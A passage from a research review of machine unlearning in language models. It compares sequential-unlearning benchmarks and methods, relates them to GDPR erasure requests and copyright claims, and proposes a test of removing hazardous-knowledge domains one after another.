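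That rule can select a collapsed model, since gibberish can pass TOFU's test. With a utility of 0.004, the harmonic mean cannot exceed 0.008, whatever the forget quality. Another of the 12 settings with a utility of 0.5 and a forget quality of 0.003 would have a harmonic mean of about 0.006, so it could have scored lower than the collapsed model. ALKN's own paper reports a utility of 0.453 and a forget quality of 0.011, for a harmonic mean of 0.021. So even by the rule that Belieni and colleagues used, none of their 12 runs came close to the published result. Their settings may have missed the range in which ALKN works, or their version may differ from the original in some other way.

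The RWKU results raise the same doubt about both rivals, O³ and ALKN. Settings were selected by the harmonic mean of utility and one minus exact memorization. The untouched model would have scored 0.40 on this measure, while the best of nine O³ settings scored 0.11 and the best of 12 ALKN settings scored 0.25. Every setting tried for either method therefore scored worse than the untouched model. O³'s detector was also run with its TOFU settings, even though the RWKU questions were quite different.

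On TOFU, three papers have tested O³ and found three different weaknesses, or none.

| Test | Model | Forget data, before and after | Retained knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* | Llama-2-7B | 85.3% to 15.5% correct | 85.8% to 84.9% correct |
| *ICCU* | Llama-2-7B | ROUGE 0.946 to 0.068 | ROUGE 0.951 to 0.863 |
| *ICCU* | Llama-3-8B | ROUGE 0.948 to 0.061 | ROUGE 0.946 to 0.779 |
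| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | ROUGE 0.83 to 0.30 | Utility 0.599 to 0.576 |

The first two rows use the same size of Llama-2 and the same three forget sets, yet retained knowledge barely changed in one and fell by 9% in the other. The remaining differences are in how the researchers fine-tuned the model, trained the adapter and scored the answers. The scoring in *ICCU* is somewhat uncertain because its answers about retained authors scored up to 0.975 on Llama-3-8B, higher than the 0.946 of the model that generated them, and a filter cannot improve answers by refusing some of them.

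The last row differs in the other direction, with high utility and incomplete forgetting. Small requests again don't explain the difference, because both first requests had 40 pairs. After that request, accuracy on the pairs fell from 85.0% to 12.5% in O³'s own paper, while ROUGE was still 0.59 in the test by Belieni and colleagues. The smaller language model may matter, but the detector is a separate network and should recognize forget questions equally well whichever model answers them.

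### How much one ranking is worth

The best evidence in these papers comes from comparing one method with and without a single change. The runs of GA with and without COP used the same code and data, and apparently the same settings, so the gap in final utility is good evidence that projection slowed the damage over those five requests. Smaller gaps need to be tested with more seeds, since TOFU scores can vary widely between otherwise identical runs. One run per method is not enough to tell whether NPO's gain of 0.036 in utility would appear again in repeated runs.

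A ranking of rival methods is weaker evidence because it also reflects how well the researchers ran each one. Belieni and colleagues had an incentive to make COP work well, and under the quota they report for TOFU, they could choose among three versions of it for every baseline setting. The same applies to the papers that introduced ALKN, O³ and ICCU. Each reports that its own method is the best or nearly the best, and these rankings cannot all be correct.

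A method's poor results in tests run by other researchers are still some evidence against it. If 12 reasonable-looking settings all ruin a model, a developer without time for a long search should be wary of the method, even if the right settings exist. The tests also favor the methods, because Belieni and colleagues chose settings by the scores after the fifth request, while a developer with a live system has to choose before the second request arrives.

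Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by reproducing a method's published result before comparing it with anything else. For ALKN, they would start with Phi-1.5 and five requests of four authors each. If utility again ends near 0.45, they can halve the requests, then change the model, then the rule for choosing settings, to see which step causes the collapse.

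## How closely do the tests resemble real privacy and copyright requests?

In an unlearning benchmark, the researcher chooses the forget set, the number of requests and their order. With real requests, the developer has a legal deadline and must find the requester's data before removing it.

### What European law requires

Lee and colleagues and *ICCU* both cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a reason for unlearning. Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data if one of six grounds applies, such as when the organization no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn the consent that its use depended on. The right has five exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal duties to keep records, and some kinds of research.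 An organization can therefore refuse some real requests, whereas benchmarks treat every request as valid.

Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Article 12(3) of the regulation requires the organization to tell the person, within one month of receiving the request, what it has done. The organization can extend that period by two further months if necessary, given the complexity and number of requests, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month.

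These rules only partly support MUSE's argument for testing sequential requests. MUSE gives an example in which Alice requests deletion and Bob does the same 31 days later. It states that the developer must fulfill each request within 30 days, and must therefore unlearn Alice's data before processing Bob's request on the updated model.

The legal period is a calendar month, which can be 31 days. If Alice's request arrives on 5 March, the developer has until the end of 5 April to answer it. Bob's request arrives 31 days after hers, on 5 April, so one run could in principle cover both. If Alice asks on 5 April instead, her deadline is 5 May and Bob's request arrives on 6 May, a day too late. With a justified extension, the developer would have until 5 July to answer Alice and could easily include Bob in the same run.

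As in the example, requests keep arriving and a developer cannot hold them indefinitely. But the deadline doesn't determine which model the second run starts from. The developer could also meet it by restarting from the original model and removing both people's data.

### Whether the right reaches the model

Article 17 covers personal data and does not mention trained models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, addressed them in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data about people in its training set and of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. Authorities must judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably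 likely to use to get the data.

France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, addresses individual requests in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026). People can exercise their rights over the training data, and also over the model if it is not anonymous. The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous. However, it accepts that a developer's response may depend on what is proportionate, which means weighing the sensitivity of the data and the harm from disclosing it against the cost and difficulty of the remedy.

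The CNIL names retraining and output filters as practical remedies, but calls the available solutions either very expensive and delicate or imperfect. It describes machine unlearning as a promising field of research. European law therefore gives people rights over some models, but has not settled whether developers must unlearn those people's data from the parameters. If a filter is enough to satisfy a request, the developer does not need to update the parameters for it, whereas MUSE tests a sequence of such updates.

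The legal standard also differs from the one in benchmarks. The EDPB's test for anonymity considers how likely it is that someone can extract personal data from the model, and it doesn't require the model to match a retrained one. A model could fail TOFU's forget-quality test because it gives abnormally poor answers about an author, yet reveal nothing about that author. It could also pass and still reveal information, since Cho and colleagues found that forget quality could improve while a model still recited the original answers.

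### How many requests, and how large

Most organizations receive very few erasure requests. For the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 authorities collected 764 responses from organizations about how they handle the right to erasure. Most had received no requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. The authorities had often chosen these organizations because they held sensitive data or very large amounts of it, so one might have expected more requests.

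These figures are only a rough guide to how many requests AI developers would receive. Most of the 7,943 organizations contacted never replied, and more than half of the responses came from public bodies such as local authorities. The survey found that customers ask for erasure more readily than job applicants or people dealing with public services. A developer that trains on web pages holds data about millions of people who have never been its customers. Many of them may not know that their data is in the training set, but a news story about the model could prompt thousands to ask at once.

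A benchmark with five or ten requests is long enough to be realistic for an organization that receives fewer than ten a year, because it covers roughly a year of requests handled separately.

Organizations also receive more removal requests than they grant. According to the EDPB, they tended to reject either few requests or more than half. The authorities that carried out enforcement actions found these rejections generally justified. Benchmarks based on celebrities or news articles may overrepresent the requests most likely to fail, because the exception for freedom of expression applies more readily to public figures and journalism.

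Unlike a privacy request, a single copyright claim can cover a whole catalog, and the claimant may be an author, a publisher or a group of authors. The GDPR's one-month deadline doesn't apply to copyright claims, and a dispute can end in a payment or a license that leaves the model unchanged. If the model does have to unlearn the work, the main difficulty is likely to be the amount of text.

A thousand novels as long as *Pride and Prejudice* contain about 150 million tokens, roughly 45 times as many as MUSE's largest news forget set. If 3,000 people a year asked for deletion and the developer found 500 tokens about each, their requests would total 1.5 million tokens a year. At that rate, privacy requests would take a century to equal one copyright claim over the thousand novels.

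Privacy requests therefore mostly test the sequence dimension, and copyright claims the size dimension. The table compares these hypothetical workloads with the nearest tests.

| Workload | Runs | Content of each run | Nearest test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 privacy requests, handled singly | 3,000 a year | One person | Xu and colleagues: 300 requests of one document | A tenth as many runs |
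| The same requests, handled monthly | 12 a year | 250 people | *ICCU*: 20 requests of five authors | A fiftieth as many people per run |
| One series of novels | 1 | About 1 million tokens | MUSE's Harry Potter forget set | Similar size |
| A catalog of 1,000 novels | 1 | About 150 million tokens | MUSE's largest news forget set | About 2% as much text |

A benchmark can be too small for a workload when measured in people and too large when measured in text. A monthly run of 250 people covers more individuals than the whole TOFU dataset, which has 200 authors. At 500 tokens per person, the run contains only 125,000 tokens, less than a sixth of one MUSE request.

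Privacy cases can also involve large deletions. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary of the EDPB opinion, lists the measures authorities can take when a developer has used personal data unlawfully. These range from deleting certain people's data to erasing part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, depending on what is proportionate. An order to erase part of a dataset could require one very large removal, much like a copyright claim.

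### Collecting requests into rounds

A developer with 3,000 requests a year would receive about eight a day, which favors the periodic rounds that *ICCU* assumes. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the CNIL accepts periodic retraining as a way to limit costs and satisfy several requests at once. Developers must then supply the updated model to their users, and may require by contract that users run only regularly updated versions. Customers would have a new version to install after every round, which is another reason to avoid daily updates.

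The next table shows how the schedule changes the workload, assuming that requests arrive evenly through the year.

| Schedule | Runs a year | People per run | Longest wait for a run | Fit with the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singly | 3,000 | 1 | Almost none | Easy, if each run is quick |
| Every two weeks | 26 | About 115 | 14 days | At least two weeks left for training and checks |
| Monthly | 12 | 250 | 31 days | No time to spare |
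| Quarterly | 4 | 750 | 92 days | Possible only with the full extension |

The monthly schedule can leave the developer only one day to process a request before the deadline. Suppose the developer runs unlearning on the first day of each month, and a request arrives on 1 January just after the run has started. The next run is on 1 February, which is also the last day for a reply, so the developer would have to unlearn, test and release the model that day. A quarterly schedule has the same problem with the extended three-month deadline, because the next run and the deadline would both fall on 1 April.

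With quarterly rounds, the developer would also have to extend the response period for most requesters. The regulation allows an extension where necessary, and a fixed policy of delaying nearly everyone is hard to reconcile with that condition. A sudden surge of requests would justify an extension better than the developer's own schedule would.

Even an unlearning schedule that meets the reply deadline could conflict with the duty to erase without undue delay. The EDPB describes a related problem with backups. Some organizations deleted personal data from them in increments over long periods, and one authority found it difficult to conclude that this met the duty. The EDPB is considering further guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. If the meaning is unclear even for ordinary backups, developers can hardly be certain how long they may make a person wait for the next unlearning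 run.

While a person waits for the next round of unlearning, a filter could reduce the harm by making the language model refuse questions about them. Similarly, the EDPB notes that an organization can restrict its use of the data while it decides whether to grant a request.

Whether fewer, larger runs preserve more utility depends on how the loss grows with the size of a run. If every run lowers utility by half a point regardless of size, four runs a year lower it by 2 points, 12 by 6 and 26 by 13. Handling requests one at a time would reduce a score of 100 to zero after 200 requests, in less than a month. But if the loss grows more than proportionally with size, removing 750 people's data in one run may do more harm than removing 250 people's data in each of three.

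The sequence ends when a developer trains a replacement model from scratch, since the new training data can leave out everything that people have asked to delete. A model that stays in service for two years goes through 24 runs if they are monthly and 52 if they are every two weeks. Tests of 20 requests, such as those in *ICCU* and by Wu and colleagues, come close to the monthly figure. However, their requests cover five authors and eight examples respectively, far fewer than a batch of 250 people. A sequence of four requests, as in MUSE, would cover four months of monthly runs.

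If an organization restores a system from a backup, the EDPB also expects it to have kept track of erasure requests and to reapply them as far as possible. By analogy, a developer who finds a fault in this month's model and returns to one from three months ago would have to repeat the removals made since then. None of the sequence tests described so far includes this step.

### Requests without a ready-made forget set

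TOFU gives the developer all 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author, but a real request may contain only a name. *ICCU* argues that forgetting a person means removing all the information associated with that person, which for an invented author includes the birthplace, parents and works. For a real person, a developer would have to find the equivalent facts in an enormous collection of web pages, without removing facts about other people who share the name.

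The training data may no longer exist either. According to the CNIL, organizations that cannot identify people in a dataset need not keep it just to answer requests. The CNIL suggests that a developer could ask people for prompts they believe show that the model has memorized their data. The developer would then build the forget set from a handful of questions and the model's replies. Such a set could easily miss facts that other questions would bring out, and benchmarks that start from the exact training text don't measure how much these gaps matter.

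Some of those replies won't come from training on the person's data. The CNIL notes that a system may have found the information through a web search, in which case changing the model would not remove it. The model may also have invented it. The CNIL gives the example of a person who objects because a model wrongly attributes criminal conduct to them or presents them as dead. There may be no document to forget, and even a model retrained without any data about the person could make the same false statement. In that case, matching the retrained model, which is the goal of most benchmarks, would not resolve the complaint.

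Repetition in the training corpus is another problem, which TOFU avoids by using invented authors. A real biography may exist as an original page, several copies, a summary and dozens of quotations. If the forget set contains only the original, training on the retain set may keep reinforcing the copies. A model retrained without the original would also still contain the facts, so an unlearned model could match it perfectly without removing what the person asked to have deleted.

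How widely to search for copies depends on whether the request concerns privacy or copyright. A privacy erasure request covers information about a person, including paraphrases of it. Copyright protects the wording of a work more than the facts in it, so a news publisher may have a strong claim against a model that reproduces its article but a weak one against a model that can state who won an election. MUSE's score for verbatim memorization therefore fits copyright requests better than its score for knowledge memorization does. TOFU aims to remove everything about an author, which is closer to a privacy request.

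Real requests can also overlap, whereas MUSE's four portions of news share no articles. Suppose an article names two people. The first asks for erasure in March, the second asks in June, and the publisher demands removal of its whole archive in September. If the developer puts the full article in the forget set each time, the model unlearns it three times, which risks the over-unlearning that Wuerkaixi and colleagues found with related requests. Unlearning only the sentences about the first person in March would avoid some of this, but the developer would then have to preserve the model's information about the second person until June.

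The same person may ask twice, perhaps because removed content has come back. The regulation lets an organization charge a fee or refuse when requests are clearly unfounded or excessive, especially if they are repetitive, but the organization must prove that the requests are unfounded or excessive. A developer who checked only the latest request after each run would not know whether the second complaint was justified. The EDPB recommends that organizations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. If a model changes every month, its developer would need to retest old removals after each run.

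## Do one-shot hazardous-knowledge tests miss damage that accumulates?

Developers can also use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge, which could help someone cause mass harm through, for example, biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. The standard test removes this knowledge once and scores the model once, so it can't detect damage that builds up over several removals. That damage could be serious. In one experiment that removed three hazardous domains in turn, a well-known method left one model barely better than guessing on a general exam. But the experiment doesn't include scores from after the first removal or from removing all three domains at once, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from repetition.

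### How the standard test works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. The version that *ICCU* uses has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about topics close to dangerous knowledge and left out anything sensitive. Guessing gives a score of 25%, and a model should score about the same after a successful removal. MMLU and the conversation test MT-Bench measure utility.

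The forget set consists of scientific papers for biology and GitHub documents for cybersecurity, and the retain set is general text from Wikipedia. Because the test questions are not in the forget set, they test whether forgetting extends from a limited sample to a whole field.

WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, because models learn this knowledge in their original training. A model that had never seen the forget set might still score above 25%, since ordinary biology can help it rule out wrong options. Pushing a model down to 25% could therefore be over-unlearning by TOFU's standard. A developer worried about misuse may accept that, because the aim is to remove a capability, even if outsiders can tell it was removed.

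The method most closely tied to WMDP is *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU). It works on a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer on text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ for the same activations before unlearning. RMU minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2,$$

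where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the retain term. On forget text, the later layers receive a meaningless signal. On retain text, they should receive the same signal as before.

One version of the WMDP paper has 4,157 questions and describes a closely related method called CUT. CUT uses the difference between the model's activations when a prompt casts it as a novice and when a prompt casts it as an expert, instead of a random direction. The table shows CUT's effect on two models. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the other scores are percentages.

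| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 to 29.3 | 42.9 to 24.9 | 58.5 to 57.0 | 7.33 to 7.20 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 to 30.9 | 45.8 to 29.2 | 72.9 to 69.0 | 7.65 to 7.11 |

Both models scored close to chance on the hazardous questions and kept most of their general ability. The damage was concentrated in the subjects closest to the hazardous material. On Zephyr-7B, MMLU scores for virology and computer security dropped sharply, while those for college biology and computer science held up. Such a loss has little effect on the overall MMLU score, which covers 57 subjects. If one subject of average size fell from 60% to 25%, the overall score would fall by only about 0.6 points.

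Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity in a single run, alternating between the two after each update, and took every score from the resulting model. They left out chemistry because they were unsure that removing it would be worth the loss of general ability. WMDP also has no equivalent of TOFU's 1%, 5% and 10% forget sets, so it doesn't measure how scores change with forget-set size or the number of requests.

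### How evaluations changed in 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations became stricter, but mostly in other ways. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an evaluation should check: whether forgetting extends to rewordings, whether other abilities survive, how much computation the method needs, how well the result withstands attacks, and how well it withstands relearning. The list does not include what happens when a developer runs unlearning on a model a second time.

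*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) has the same gap, because each model goes through only one removal of one domain. Ronchetti used 800 passages to remove cybersecurity knowledge from four open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The evaluation is far more demanding than the 2024 protocol. It includes WMDP's cybersecurity questions, all of MMLU, and pairs of similar harmless and hazardous requests. For one model, Ronchetti also tested prompts that open with harmless examples and ran 100 steps of fine-tuning to try to restore the knowledge.

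Two papers on sequential unlearning removed WMDP's domains one at a time. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* removed two of the three domains, and *ICCU* removed all of them. In 2026, Xu and colleagues still classed WMDP as a dataset that focuses mainly on a single removal.

### Reasons to test only once

A developer has much more control over removing hazardous knowledge than over handling privacy requests. Nobody outside the company decides what to remove next, and no one-month deadline applies. Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who sends many deletion requests to make a model collapse, but this is not a threat if the developer alone chooses what to remove. The developer can also do all the unlearning before release, which Li and colleagues name as one of the main uses of unlearning.

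Restarting from the original model is also easier for hazardous knowledge than for privacy requests, where it means keeping data that people wanted deleted. The forget set for a hazardous domain consists largely of published papers and public documents, which the developer has no similar duty to discard. The developer may also have a reason to keep the original model in service. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, access to that model.

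Restarting adds little computation when there are few domains. A developer who adds ten domains one at a time and restarts from the original model each time has to process 55 domains instead of 10, which may still take little computation compared with training the model. A developer who can always restart never has to unlearn an already unlearned model, so a sequence test would cover a situation that doesn't arise.

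Even with restarts, the last of those ten runs removes ten domains together, while WMDP's results cover two. If the damage grows faster than the number of domains, a good score after removing two is weak evidence that a model would score well after removing ten.

### Where a second removal would come from

The list of hazards will probably change. WMDP left chemistry for later and included areas of biology whose risks it treats as still emerging. The list could also grow because a removal fails. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts it retains. A developer who discovers this has to remove more material, which is likely to be closer to useful science than the material already removed.

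Restarting from the original model can also mean repeating work unrelated to unlearning. If a developer removes biology knowledge and then spends months training the model to follow instructions and use tools, going back to the original to remove biology and chemistry together means repeating that later training. People who download an unlearned model can't restart unless they also have the original.

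Some services would need repeated unlearning by design. Customers who can fine-tune a company's model could use fine-tuning to restore hazardous knowledge, so Li and colleagues propose that the company apply unlearning after fine-tuning and before serving the customer's model. If the company had already applied unlearning to its base model, this would be a second removal. Each further round of fine-tuning would add another, and the company could not start over without losing the customer's legitimate training.

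Hazardous and useful knowledge overlap, so each removal also damages useful knowledge. Ronchetti found that MMLU accuracy fell in every setting where WMDP accuracy fell substantially, even though the method is designed to leave the activations for harmless questions on similar topics unchanged. On Granite-4.2-3B, one version reduced cybersecurity accuracy from 38.4% to 28.1% and MMLU accuracy from 52.4% to 32.3%. That single removal erased almost three quarters of the model's margin over guessing on MMLU. On Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but cybersecurity accuracy fell by only 1.3.

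The Granite model still responded to 99.8% of the harmless requests, but this score counts any answer that isn't a refusal, whether or not it is correct. A developer who monitored only this score could remove one domain after another without seeing any damage.

Hazardous domains also overlap. Biology and chemistry share more vocabulary and basic science than either shares with cybersecurity, so removing one may partly remove the other. In cascading degradation, this partial forgetting makes a later removal more harmful. Removing both domains together would handle the shared material in one run, but it could damage that material more than removing one domain would.

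### Biology and chemistry in two requests

The experiment in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* removed biology and chemistry knowledge from Llama-2-7B in two requests. The forget data were the WMDP questions themselves, split 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The paper compares its method, O³, with preference optimization and a second-order variant, which both change all the model's parameters and had access to retain data. The table gives percent accuracy on the current request's test questions and on retained material.

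| Method | Test questions, request 1 | Retained, request 1 | Test questions, request 2 | Retained, request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization | 33.9 | 55.0 | 24.8 | 55.9 |
| Second-order variant | 26.4 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 57.2 |
| O³ | 24.8 | 55.3 | 12.8 | 57.2 |

Retained accuracy did not fall under any method. For O³, this is weak evidence about accumulated damage, because the original parameters never change and a harmless question can bypass the adapter. The other two rows are stronger evidence, since both methods modified the model itself twice.

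But two requests are a very short sequence. When the same paper removed four school subjects in turn, the two rivals finished only 2 to 3 points below O³ on outside question sets, where O³ nearly matched the original model. A loss that gradual would be hard to detect after two requests. The WMDP results also include no score from before unlearning, so they can't show any loss from the first request. Nor do they include biology scores after the removal of chemistry, or the reverse, so they can't show whether the first removal lasted.

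O³'s 12.8% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Either the model often failed to give a valid option, or it had learned to avoid the correct one, which it can only do consistently if it still has some information about the answer. Part of the gap could be chance, because a fifth of Chemistry's 408 questions is only about 82, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 points at 25%.

Training on exam questions is also a narrower task than WMDP's original one. It exposes the model to the test's format and style during unlearning, whereas under the original protocol the model unlearns from papers and the forgetting must generalize to questions.

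A related experiment in the same paper removed toxic behavior from Llama-2-7B in three requests, with 200 examples in all. Toxicity fell at each step, and TruthfulQA scores rose slightly under all three methods. But toxicity is a behavior, and removing it does not necessarily disturb scientific knowledge. The training was also light, with fewer than 70 examples in each request.

### Three domains in turn

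*ICCU* instead refuses questions that match a stored set of rules. On Qwen3-14B, after the deletion requests for all three domains, it refused 96.0% of biology questions, 94.3% of cybersecurity questions and 95.3% of chemistry questions. It also refused 3.3% of MMLU questions.

The three domains barely interfered with each other. Llama-3-8B refused 97.3% of biology questions with only the biology rules active and 96.8% with all three sets active. The rate of wrong refusals on MMLU was 1.9% with the biology rules alone, 3.0% with the cybersecurity rules and 1.3% with the chemistry rules. With all three sets active, it was 3.1%, half the sum of the separate rates.

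These figures cannot measure accumulated damage to the parameters, because ICCU doesn't change any. They are also a weak test of how well the rules cover a domain. ICCU appears to derive its rules from the same WMDP questions it is later scored on, and it sets the distance for triggering the rule check so that 95% of each request's own questions fall within it, so high refusal rates on those questions are partly a result of the method's setup.

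The same paper's comparison with other methods provides more relevant evidence. It tested four methods that change the model's parameters: gradient ascent (GA), NPO, RMU and LUNAR, which redirects activations toward those the model produces when it says it cannot answer. Each method was applied one request at a time, in the order biology, cybersecurity, chemistry. The table shows accuracy in percent after the last request, with O³ for comparison.

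| Method | Qwen3-14B: biology / cyber / chemistry | Qwen3-14B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: biology / cyber / chemistry | Llama-3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 / 57.9 / 59.1 | 74.7 | 69.7 / 42.0 / 51.5 | 60.6 |
| GA | 25.5 / 27.8 / 23.7 | 23.9 | 28.8 / 25.5 / 29.9 | 30.2 |
| NPO | 26.3 / 27.1 / 24.4 | 25.1 | 27.9 / 26.1 / 28.8 | 31.5 |
| RMU | 46.1 / 42.5 / 39.9 | 59.9 | 29.3 / 27.7 / 25.5 | 26.4 |
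| LUNAR | 44.8 / 41.7 / 38.5 | 61.2 | 28.1 / 26.9 / 24.8 | 27.8 |
| O³ | 25.6 / 26.7 / 23.0 | 61.9 | 25.6 / 26.7 / 23.2 | 49.8 |

RMU left Llama-3-8B with low scores in the hazardous domains, but the model's MMLU score was only 26.4%, so it could no longer answer questions on almost any subject. On Qwen3-14B, RMU did less damage but also removed much less hazardous knowledge. The biology score was still 46.1%, and MMLU fell by 14.8 points. Neither model had both low hazardous scores and intact general knowledge, a combination that CUT nearly achieved in 2024.

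Comparing these losses of 14.8 and 34.2 points with CUT's 1.5 and 3.9 doesn't show that the sequence caused the extra damage. The models differ, RMU is not identical to CUT, and the sequence includes chemistry, which Li and colleagues had left out because they feared that unlearning it would harm general performance. RMU was also a baseline in a paper proposing another method, so its settings may have been unsuitable, and that could ruin a model in the first run. An MMLU score after the biology request would have helped show whether the damage accumulated. If Llama-3-8B had already dropped to 30% by then, a one-shot test would have caught the problem.

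O³ freezes the original model, yet its MMLU score on Qwen3-14B fell from 74.7% to 61.9%. The likely cause is that its detector switched on the adapter for many ordinary questions. O³'s own paper reported no such loss after two domains. Freezing the model therefore prevents damage to its parameters but does not guarantee that users get the same answers as before.

Xu and colleagues test the longest sequence that includes harmful content, but their main results do not separate the harmful items in PCH from the personal and copyrighted ones. The harmful items, such as rumors, are a useful stand-in for content moderation, but removing them soon after teaching them to the model is very different from removing part of a science the model learned in its original training.

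### How far findings from TOFU and MUSE carry over

Hazardous domains are much broader than the forget sets in TOFU and MUSE. TOFU's largest standard set covers 20 invented authors, and facts about them are of no use for other tasks. Knowledge of biology, by contrast, helps a model answer questions about medicine, farming and food. Older knowledge may also be harder to remove cleanly, as Kawakami and colleagues found with real celebrities. For both reasons, TOFU and MUSE may understate the harm from one removal.

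However, accumulated damage may matter less for hazardous knowledge because there are fewer removals. A developer might remove one hazardous domain a year, whereas privacy requests could require a run every month. A developer who expects to make five large removals has little reason to worry about collapse after 25 small ones, though on TOFU five runs were enough to remove most of a model's utility.

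The loss function matters most for methods such as RMU. Gradient ascent can increase the forget-set loss without limit, which caused much of the worst damage on TOFU and MUSE. RMU moves activations toward a fixed target, and its forget loss stops changing the model once they reach it. Li and colleagues also updated only three layers with CUT, while most TOFU experiments train the whole model. Such limits may slow the damage, as layer selection did for FIT.

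RMU could still suffer from overlap between requests, depending on how the developer chooses the random direction. Suppose the biology run has moved some text that biology and chemistry share to the target $c\,u_1$, and the chemistry run uses a new direction $u_2$. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance to the new target is about

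$$\|c\,u_1 - c\,u_2\|^2 \approx 2c^2.$$

For text that the biology run did not change, the squared distance is about $\|h_0\|^2 + c^2$. If $c$ is larger than the usual size of the activations, the shared text starts further from its target than unchanged text does. The chemistry run would then push harder on material the model has already lost, as in cascading degradation. If the developer reuses $u_1$, the shared text is already at its target, so the chemistry run pushes it almost not at all. These predictions follow from the formula, and an experiment could easily test them by running the same sequence with one direction and with several.

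The retain term requires a similar choice. If the chemistry run holds activations close to those of the latest model, it also preserves the damage that the biology run did to virology. If it uses the original model instead, it pulls any biology in the Wikipedia text back toward its original activations, which could restore what the first run removed. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because similar text led the model to relearn. In a sequence, the retain text would have to differ from every domain removed so far, so it would protect the neighboring sciences less and less.

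Klochkov's result on MUSE suggests that a large and varied retain set can help preserve utility over four requests. WMDP's Wikipedia text is similarly general, but it did not protect virology and computer security in a single run, and repeating the run would not protect them any better.

The metrics also have different floors. WMDP and MMLU scores both level off near 25%, when a model is guessing, so neither can measure further damage. TOFU's model utility can fall almost to zero. If a sequence of deletions were scored only by WMDP and MMLU, the scores could drop sharply at the first step and then stay flat, even if the model later lost its ability to write coherent sentences.

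The TOFU and MUSE results give good reason to suspect that repeatedly removing hazardous domains does extra harm, but developers can't use them to predict how much. The collapse of Llama-3-8B under RMU shows that a fixed target doesn't guarantee that a method is safe, but not that three runs are worse than one.

### A test that would answer the question

The three WMDP domains are enough for a first test. Deletion requests for them can arrive in six orders, but many of the runs overlap. For example, the two orders that begin with biology share the same first model. The table lists every model needed to test one method on one original model.

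| Removal | Starting model | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | Original | 3 |
| A second domain | Model with one domain removed | 6 |
| A third domain | Model with two domains removed | 6 |
| Two domains in one run | Original | 3 |
| All three domains in one run | Original | 1 |

That makes 19 unlearning runs. The last two rows provide the joint comparison and also show what a developer would get by restarting whenever a domain is added. Each domain should receive the same number of updates in every run, so that a sequence of three domains gets as much training as a joint run of three. A second version could match the runs by their scores on the hazardous questions.

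After every run, the experimenter would score all three domains, including those not yet removed. A drop in chemistry accuracy after the biology run would show how much the two domains overlap. A rise in biology accuracy after the chemistry run would suggest that the removed biology knowledge had re-emerged, provided the model still works.

Measuring utility requires at least three scores: all of MMLU, the MMLU subjects closest to the removed domains, and a test such as GSM8K on which guessing scores almost nothing. The nearby subjects need extra questions because an average MMLU subject has only about 250, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points, too wide to track a gradual decline.

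The main result would be the difference in utility between the joint model and each of the six final sequential models. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the choice of questions alone would rarely produce a gap of much more than 1 point between two models. If all six sequential models finish within 2 points of the joint model on MMLU and do no worse than it on the nearby subjects, one-shot tests are a fair guide for a developer with a few domains to remove. If removing chemistry does more harm after biology than after cybersecurity, the likely reason is overlap between the domains. If, in all six orders, removing the third domain lowers utility more than removing that same domain first, earlier damage is making later removals worse.

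Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary. For RMU, the seed also changes the target direction. Training several original models from scratch is too expensive, so the experimenter would need to use several existing ones. Using several models matters because, in *ICCU*, RMU left Qwen3-14B damaged but working and reduced Llama-3-8B to guessing.

After the last removal, evaluators could check for relearning by applying Ronchetti's 100-step fine-tuning to the first domain in the sequence. Comparing the result with the same fine-tuning on a model from which only that domain had been removed would show whether later removals had made the knowledge easier to recover, even if its WMDP score had stayed at 25%.

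Li and colleagues describe forget corpora only for biology and cybersecurity, so before chemistry could be included, someone would have to assemble a corpus for it and decide who may have access. Longer sequences would be easier to test with harmless subjects. The WMDP paper also includes unlearning tasks based on MMLU, and an experimenter could extend the idea to ten ordinary academic subjects, removed one after another. Those subjects overlap with the rest of a model's knowledge much as hazardous domains do, and researchers could publish all the data.

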